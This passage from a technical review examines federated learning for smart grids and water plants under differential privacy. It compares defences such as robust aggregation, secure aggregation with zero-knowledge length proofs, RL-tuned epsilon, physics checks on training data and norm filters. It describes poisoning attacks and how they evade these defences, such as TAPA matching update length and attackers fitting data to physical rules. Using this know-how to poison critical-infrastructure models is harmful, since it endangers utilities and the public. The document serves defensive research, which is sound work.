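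DP-BREM adds only 8% to 16% to each client's running time, but its privacy guarantee covers single records and relies on a trusted server. Protecting a whole client would require enough noise to mask a possible change of 2C. If C equals the clipping bound for single records and each client uses 100 records per round, this would take 200 times as much noise.

### Newer designs

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* that DP-BREM's error rate contradicts a known lower bound. They attribute the contradiction to DP-BREM's assumption that all honest clients' momentums follow the same distribution, which is unrealistic when clients hold different data. The contradiction weakens DP-BREM's convergence theory but not its measured accuracy. Their method, which they tested on MNIST, works under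 local noise without assuming that gradients are bounded in length, but its error bound still grows with the number of parameters.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proved that the conflict between privacy and robustness can be small when the server is trusted and privacy is client-level. In the paper's lower bound, f attackers among n clients multiply the accuracy loss from privacy by 1 + f/n. Ten attackers among 100 clients therefore add 10% to the accuracy loss that privacy would cause for the 90 honest clients alone.

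Their algorithm, ByzULDP, matches this bound for strongly convex problems, apart from constants and a factor that depends on the problem's shape. It uses the trimmed mean because averaging many values limits how far one client can move the result. By their formula, when 250 of 1,000 clients are malicious, one client can move the trimmed mean about 2.2 times as far as it could move a plain average. Before trimming, the server blends every client's momentum with the previous round's noisy result, which brings the updates closer together and reduces the noise each round needs.

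Xiang and colleagues tested this case on MNIST and images of clothing, with 250 malicious clients out of 1,000. Each client held data from only two of the ten classes. Under privacy noise, the trimmed mean consistently did best. Within their framework, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping, the rule that DP-BREM uses, reached a useful accuracy, while the median did not.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CAFCOR, an algorithm that does not need a trusted server. Each pair of clients shares a random seed that nobody else knows and uses it to generate noise that largely cancels when the server combines their updates. But with 100 clients, ten attackers and 10,000 parameters, the bounds that Xiang and colleagues compare imply that attackers add about 1,000% to the error from privacy in CAFCOR, compared with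 about 10% in ByzULDP. These are theoretical upper bounds that omit constants, so the measured gap could be much smaller.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested a trimmed mean with client-level privacy on a simulated fraud and clinical-risk task. Five of the 20 clients were malicious. The combination scored roughly four times as high on the rarer class as averaging with or without privacy noise. Its advantage shrank as the noise grew, and it failed when the share of attackers approached the share of values the server trimmed.

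The privacy in that test may be weaker than intended. If the server drops the five highest and five lowest of 20 values, it averages only ten, so one honest client can move the result twice as far as it could with all 20. The noise should double to compensate, but the paper leaves an exact accounting of this effect to future work.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is another way to avoid both a trusted server and heavy local noise. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives vectors that look random, but the secret vectors cancel in the sum.

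Since the server never sees individual updates, the noise only has to protect their total. In the running example, each of the 100 clients can add noise of length 48C instead of 484C, and the noise in the average falls from 48C to 4.8C, the same as under central privacy. Malicious clients may leave out their share, so honest ones have to add more. If only 70 of the 100 are certain to be honest, each client has to add about 20% more noise.

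The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need to compare individual updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust rules generally assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. A server that cannot see individual updates also cannot clip them, which makes model replacement possible again.

### Proving that an update is short enough

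Cryptography can restore the limit on length. A client first sends a commitment, which fixes the values of its update without revealing them. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the squared entries add up to at most C² and reveals nothing else about them. *Armadillo* (2025) describes the ACORN protocol, in which clients also prove that they added their secret masks correctly. Otherwise a client could prove that one update is within the limit and send another.

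Such a proof restores the central guarantee against a few malicious clients, provided someone also adds the right noise. The server still cannot detect outliers, because it cannot see an update's direction.

The proof also has to cover the update before the client adds noise. A limit on the noisy update would have to allow for about 48C of noise from honest clients, and an attacker could use nearly all of that allowance for poison.

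DP-BREM+, the version of DP-BREM for an untrusted server, therefore separates the two. Each client splits its clipped update into pieces and distributes them among the other clients, who jointly check its length. The clients then generate the noise together, so that none of them knows or controls it. This works if only a minority of clients are malicious. Gu and colleagues considered a simpler design with a second, independent server, but thought it might be impractical. Two organisations that already check each other, such as a utility and its regulator, might be able to run the two servers.

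These checks can require a lot of computation. In DP-BREM+, each client's work grows with the product of the numbers of clients, malicious clients and parameters. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and 10,000 parameters, that product is 10 million. Gu and colleagues did not run the cryptography, so their overhead figure of 8% to 16% excludes it.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses a separate commitment for every parameter and another for the update's length. Such a commitment typically takes 32 bytes, compared with four for an ordinary parameter. A meter training a model with 10,000 parameters would send about 320 kilobytes of commitments per round on top of its 40-kilobyte update, and a model with a million parameters would need 32 megabytes of commitments. The scheme can also use group signatures to stop one client from submitting several updates.

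*RAIN* (2026) presents a two-server design that avoids comparing distances between updates, since privacy noise makes those distances unreliable. Even a perfect proof about an update cannot establish that the meter readings behind it are true. Verifying the readings requires comparing them with physical measurements from elsewhere on the grid.

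## Defences proposed for critical systems

Researchers have designed a few defences specifically for power and water systems. These defences set the amount of privacy noise automatically, check clients' training data against physical laws, or discard models of unusual size. Operators can also add safeguards outside the training process, such as protected hardware and limits on what a model may control. Hardly anyone has tested these measures alongside privacy noise, which means much of the case for or against them is inferred from how they work.

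### Letting a program choose ε

Hossain and colleagues proposed a defence together with their attacks on household electricity data. Because more noise gives the attacker more scope to poison the model, they look for an ε that balances privacy, accuracy and resistance to poisoning. To find it, they use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually learns which ones bring the highest rewards.

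The agent's state consists of the current ε, the shared model's loss in normal training (f) and its loss under attack (m). In the 2022 version, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring both losses in advance, by simulating training at each ε with and without the attack. At each step, the agent can raise ε by one or two units, lower it by the same amounts or leave it unchanged. The reward is

reward = ψ₁ · m_max/m + ψ₂ · f_max/f + ψ₃/ε

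Here m_max and f_max are the largest recorded losses, and the designer chooses the weights ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃. Low losses increase the first two terms, and strong privacy increases the third.

The agent stores an estimated value Q for every action in every state. When action a in state s earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + ζ · max Q(s′, a′)]

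The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and the discount factor ζ sets how much future rewards count. The agent starts by choosing every action at random and ends by choosing 5% of them at random.

In the best of the 2022 runs, with α = 0.001 and ζ = 0.5, the reward levelled off after about 100 episodes, but the average change in the Q-values approached zero only after about 60,000. These figures are consistent because an agent can find the best action long before its estimates settle. With ζ = 1, the Q-values had not settled by the end of training at any of the three learning rates. The 2021 version by Hossain and colleagues used that discount factor and showed only a rising reward curve, so it is weak evidence even of convergence.

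Convergence shows that the agent has found the ε with the highest reward, but attacks may still do significant harm at that ε. Suppose simulations gave the losses in the next table. The last two columns show the reward when all three weights are 1 and when the designer raises the privacy weight ψ₃ to 5.

| ε | Loss under attack | Loss without attack | Reward, equal weights | Reward, ψ₃ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
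| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

The agent settles on ε = 1 when the weights are equal and on ε = 0.5 when privacy has the higher weight. At ε = 0.5, the attack leaves the model with two and a half times the loss. The agent converges equally well in both cases. Someone who already has the table could find the best ε by comparing three numbers, without reinforcement learning.

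Hossain and colleagues report the rewards and the changes in the Q-values. They do not run the attack at the chosen ε and compare the damage with that at other settings, which would be a useful test.

When the agent raises ε, the attacker can hide only a smaller shift, but the clients lose some privacy. Doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 halves the shift that can be hidden at a given γ and loosens the privacy limit e^ε from about 1.6 to 2.7. The attacker can restore the original shift by accepting four times the divergence from honest noise, and this larger divergence matters only if the server runs a detector sensitive enough to pick it up. Under central privacy, a higher ε also weakens the guarantee that limits what a few malicious clients can achieve.

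In the 2021 design, the agent picks ε in every round, using the clients' latest models. An attacker who increases the loss might push the agent towards a higher ε and so expose honest clients' data. The design also breaks an assumption of ordinary privacy accounting, that the noise level does not depend on private data. The 2022 paper suggests choosing ε offline, during the design phase. This prevents live manipulation, and it also avoids the accounting problem if the designer uses public or simulated data.

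Hossain and colleagues also use the expected loss to detect attacks. They infer a large attack if the observed loss is much higher than expected from the simulations. However, a heatwave or a change in tariffs could also raise the loss of a load forecast, and the check would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

### Checking training data against physics

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines the data a client trains on instead of the update it sends. In the paper's scenario, several water plants train a shared intrusion detector. The detector learns to compress and reconstruct normal sensor readings, and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new readings badly. A malicious plant mixes recordings of attacks into its supposedly normal data. The detector then learns to reconstruct those as well, and raises no alarm when a similar attack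 happens.

Sensor readings in a water plant have to obey physical rules. For a tank with a base area A, the change in water level ΔL over a time Δt must satisfy

A · ΔL = (inflow − outflow) · Δt

If a tank with a base of 2 square metres fills at 3.6 cubic metres an hour, it gains five litres in five seconds, so its level must rise by 2.5 millimetres. If the readings show the level falling, at least one of them is wrong. Other rules link pumps and valves to flow meters, since a running pump should move roughly its usual amount of water and a stopped pump should move none.

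Software extracts these rules from a clean recording of the plant and sets each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the error that 99.9% of normal readings stay within. The server excludes a client from the round if more than 1% of the rows in its training data break a rule.

Nijsse and colleagues tested the check on two physical testbeds, the SWaT treatment plant and the WADI distribution network, and on BATADAL, a simulated city network. The check accepted all 25 sets of honest data. On SWaT and BATADAL, it rejected all the fabricated data in which attackers had broken the link between sensors, for example by shifting pump states by five minutes. On WADI, which has no usable tank rules, it accepted about a quarter of the batches in which attackers had scaled the flows.

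Recordings of real attacks are harder to reject because many of them satisfy the rules. The check covered 12 of SWaT's 35 recorded attacks with five rules and 20 with nine. On WADI it covered 3 of 14. Nijsse and colleagues loosened the criteria for accepting rules after the first five missed a ten-hour attack, so the figure of 20 partly reflects tuning on the test data.

The main experiment used SWaT with ten clients, three of them malicious. The table gives average results over 20 runs for plain averaging and nine rules.

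| Training | Targeted attack readings detected | Overall F1 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients only | 19.8% | 0.771 |
| Replayed attacks, no check | 13.3% | 0.773 |
| Attacks adjusted to fit the rules, no check | 17.1% | 0.770 |
| Attacks adjusted to fit the rules, with check | 18.6% | 0.770 |

The defence recovered about 82% of the detection lost to the original attack. Pooled over five aggregation rules, the figure was 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). But the detector was weak against these attacks even without poisoning, flagging only a fifth of the targeted readings.

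The ten clients were also slices of one plant's record, each about six and a half hours long. Separate plants have different tanks and pumps, so each would need its own rules. Someone would then have to make sure that a malicious plant did not supply a false "clean" recording for deriving its rules.

### What an attacker who respects the physics can do

In the last two rows of the table, the attacker knows all the rules and their tolerances. The attacker keeps the pump and valve states unchanged and alters the other readings only as much as needed to pass the check. This adjustment alone removed about half of the damage, because it distorted the attack patterns. On SWaT, 38 of 60 adjusted batches passed the check with nine rules, and 51 of 60 passed with five.

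This attacker was fairly crude. One adjusted batch had a flow meter reading of minus 62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would reject. A better attacker would search directly for the most harmful data that obeys the rules, and Nijsse and colleagues leave open how much damage such an attack could do.

An attacker can also choose an attack the rules do not cover, or reorder pieces of honest recordings. Reordered recordings broke the rules in at most 0.36% of rows, because only the joins between pieces looked wrong. A client that trains on honest data but then tampers with its update always passes. With plain averaging, reversing the update's sign lowered the detector's targeted detection by 7.1 percentage points, so the server still needs a defence against false updates.

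Clients can pass the check without revealing their readings. Each client commits cryptographically to 1,024 rows, the server picks 32 at random, and the client proves that at most one of those 32 breaks a rule. The proof takes 12 seconds to compute and needs 3.8 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on a plant's server but not on a household meter. Honest batches pass 98.5% of the time, and the check rejects 99.8% of unadjusted attack batches, in which more than a fifth of the rows break a rule.

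Sampling makes the check looser for smaller violations. If 3% of a batch's rows break a rule, three times the limit, the chance that at most one of 32 sampled rows does so is

0.97³² + 32 · 0.03 · 0.97³¹ ≈ 75%

More seriously, nothing ties the update to the committed data. A client can prove that one batch is honest and train on another, in which case the check gives no protection. Nijsse and colleagues suggest that auditors could rerun the training in randomly chosen rounds, which would require revealing those batches.

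The paper treats privacy clipping as a form of norm clipping, which its tests covered, but those tests did not include differential privacy noise. Noise added to the updates should not weaken the physics check, which looks only at the data, and this is an advantage over filters that compare noisy updates. But the noise would weaken whatever filter the server uses against false updates, and an auditor could reproduce a noisy update only if the client had also committed to its random numbers. Noise added to the readings would make honest data break the physics check's rules.

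The method may be hard to apply to electricity. On a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three weak rules, and the check admitted everything. A power grid obeys strict physical laws, but a false data injection of the form Hc satisfies the linear grid equations exactly, as it does in state estimation, so a check based on those equations would admit it. A single household's readings offer even less to check, apart from the maximum power its connection can carry.

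### A filter for smart grids and the attack that beats it

Zhang and Sikdar (2025) propose a much simpler defence in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, then show how to defeat it. At the National University of Singapore, they simulated ten grid nodes jointly training a model to classify voltage disturbances. Each example contains 128 voltage measurements over two cycles, and the five classes are normal, third harmonic, fifth harmonic, voltage dip and transient.

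The server computes the length of each client's parameter vector, discards the longest and the shortest, and averages the rest. It then moves the shared model a tenth of the way towards that average. The rule is meant to exclude attackers who scale up their models to outweigh the others, and clients whose models have barely trained. Without an attack, the shared model classified every test example correctly.

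The rule stopped PoisonGAN, an existing attack that scales up its malicious models, in eight of the nine settings. In the other, which had three compromised nodes and six clients per round, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on average.

However, length does not indicate direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5 but point in opposite directions. Zhang and Sikdar's own attack, TAPA, exploits this weakness. The attacker generates artificial examples of every class, labels them with the shared model, and trains an honest reference model on them. The attacker then trains a malicious model to label third harmonics as transients, penalising any difference in length from the reference model.

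With two compromised nodes and six clients per round, TAPA's success rate averaged 77% over 100 rounds, and accuracy on the other classes stayed above 99%. One compromised node was not enough to change the shared model's predictions. Every simulated round included at least one attacker, which random selection would not guarantee.

The trimmed mean worked better against TAPA. The attack's highest average success rate was 56%, and it failed completely when all ten clients took part. But an attack adapted from work by Fang and colleagues succeeded 88% of the time against the trimmed mean and 81% against the length rule, so a grid operator who does not know which attack to expect has little reason to prefer either defence.

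Zhang and Sikdar mention privacy leakage as a risk of federated learning, but they neither measure it nor add privacy noise. Strong local noise would make the length rule almost useless, because it gives all honest updates nearly the same length. The server would discard two clients largely by chance, and would almost never discard an attacker who matched the typical length.

They suggest several further safeguards without testing them. The server could start from a model trained on trusted data, watch how each client's updates change over time, or hold back new updates until several independent clients show the same trend. It could also generate artificial test data from the shared model, but they note that this fails if the model is already poisoned, because the test data would contain the same errors.

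### Safeguards outside the learning algorithm

**Authenticated devices.** If each meter signs its updates with a secret key stored in protected hardware, outsiders cannot alter updates in transit or invent extra clients. The strongest untargeted attack by Wang, Tong and colleagues relied on reading honest updates, which encrypting the connection prevents. Authentication does not help against a genuine meter that an attacker has taken over, because its signature remains valid.

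**Attested noise.** A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. It could clip the update and add the noise where the device's owner cannot interfere. In the running example, one client could then deliberately move the average by at most 0.01C, instead of almost 5C.

The hardware must also release only one result per round. If a client can run the program 1,000 times and choose which result to send, the noise in that result will typically have a component of about 3.2σ in the client's chosen direction, which is 16 times the clipping limit C. Nijsse and colleagues note that trusted hardware verifies the computation but not the data, so a client can still train on false readings.

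**Trusted validation data.** A server with its own reliable data can test each new shared model before using it, as in the study by Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues. But the data must cover the right cases. In the water experiment, poisoning cut detection of the targeted attacks by a third without lowering the overall F1 score, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed the poisoning.

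A server can also use trusted data to judge individual updates. FLTrust gives more weight to clients whose updates point in the same direction as one the server computes from clean data. In tests by Nijsse and colleagues, it limited the loss in targeted detection to between 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points, compared with 6.0 to 8.6 for plain averaging. Strong local noise would remove this advantage. If the noise is 484 times as long as the true update, the cosine between an honest client's noisy update and a perfect reference averages about 0.002, and random variation shifts it by about 0.01.

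**Staged release and rollback.** An operator can run a new model alongside the old one without acting on its output, then use it in one district, and then everywhere. The operator should also keep earlier versions to return to. Releasing the same differentially private model in more places uses no additional privacy budget. However, a trial in a mild month will not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a heatwave, so models for rare conditions also need simulated tests.

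Reverting to an earlier model uses no additional privacy budget, but retraining on the same clients' data does. Two full training runs, each at ε = 1, can bring the total to ε = 2. An attacker who repeatedly forces the operator to retrain can therefore use up the clients' privacy budget or push the operator into accepting a poorer model.

Finding out which client poisoned the model requires stored updates from individual clients. Under local differential privacy, the server can keep and re-examine the noisy updates without further privacy loss. Under central differential privacy, it would have to keep the unprotected updates, which a thief could use to reconstruct the clients' data. With secure aggregation, the server never sees individual updates, so it cannot store them.

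**Limits on what a model may control.** An operator can cap a model's influence with a rule that does not depend on the training. In the earlier example, a forecast that ran 5% too low cost an electricity supplier with 100 megawatts of demand about €880,000 a year. Keeping the model within 2% of an independent weather-based forecast would limit that loss to about €350,000 a year, provided the independent forecast is right on average. The cap works at any noise level and even against an attacker who controls the server. However, it also overrides the model on unusual days when the model is right and the independent forecast is wrong.

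### Official guidance

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on privacy claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidance organises the factors that a buyer should consider into a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. NIST cites a vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database as an example of a claim that needs scrutiny.

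A vendor's claim of "ε = 1" means little to a utility without the matching δ, the number of training rounds it covers and the unit it protects. Because of the risk of poisoning, the utility should also ask who adds the noise and what happens if a client omits it.

NIST also advises combining federated learning with a method that limits what the finished model reveals, and describes differential privacy as the strongest such method known. Naomi Lefkovitz, who co-wrote the draft guidelines, gave a similar assessment when they came out in 2023, but added that differential privacy "won't prevent all types of attacks", NIST reported.

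Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The main guidance on using AI there is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They ask operators to do four things:

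- understand the risks of AI and train their staff
- consider whether there is a good case for using AI, and manage the data and the vendors involved
- set up governance and test models continuously
- build in human oversight and failsafes, and include AI in incident response plans.

CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate AI data and models to cause wrong results or bypass safety measures. They advise keeping ordinary protections such as access control, auditing and encryption. They also point out that collecting operational data in one place is risky because intruders can use it to plan more precise attacks, which is an argument for federated learning.

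Neither publication focuses on how privacy noise and poisoning interact. NIST says its guidelines are meant to help readers judge privacy claims, and no section heading in CISA's guidance mentions federated learning or differential privacy. An operator therefore has to combine the two. Strong local noise might satisfy a privacy reviewer but leave the security team unable to tell honest updates from malicious ones. The team would then have to monitor the shared model's behaviour instead.

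### The defences compared

The table includes robust aggregation and cryptographic length proofs for comparison.

| Defence | Attacker it addresses | Must the server see individual updates? | Evidence under differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ε by reinforcement learning | Client or link, also server in the 2021 version | No, if the designer chooses ε offline | Reward and Q-values converged, but no reported attack damage at the chosen ε |
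| Physics check on training data | Client with false data | No | Not tested with noise |
| Discarding the longest and shortest models | Client that scales up its model | Yes | Not tested, and strong local noise should defeat it |
| Robust aggregation | Client | Yes | Mixed, and much better when a trusted server adds the noise |
| Cryptographic length proofs | Client that sends oversized updates | No | Mathematical guarantees, few practical tests |
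| Authentication and encryption | Link, fake clients | No | No attack tests, but noise does not affect them |
| Attested clipping and noise | Client that breaks the privacy rules | No | No attack tests, but enforces the clipping that limits each client |
| Validation of the shared model | Client | No | Detected simple attacks under local noise, with a weaker signal as noise grew |
| Staged release and rollback | Client, link or server | No, except to identify the culprit | Not tested, and retraining uses more privacy budget |
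| Limits on the model's output | Client, link or server | No | Not tested, but independent of the noise |
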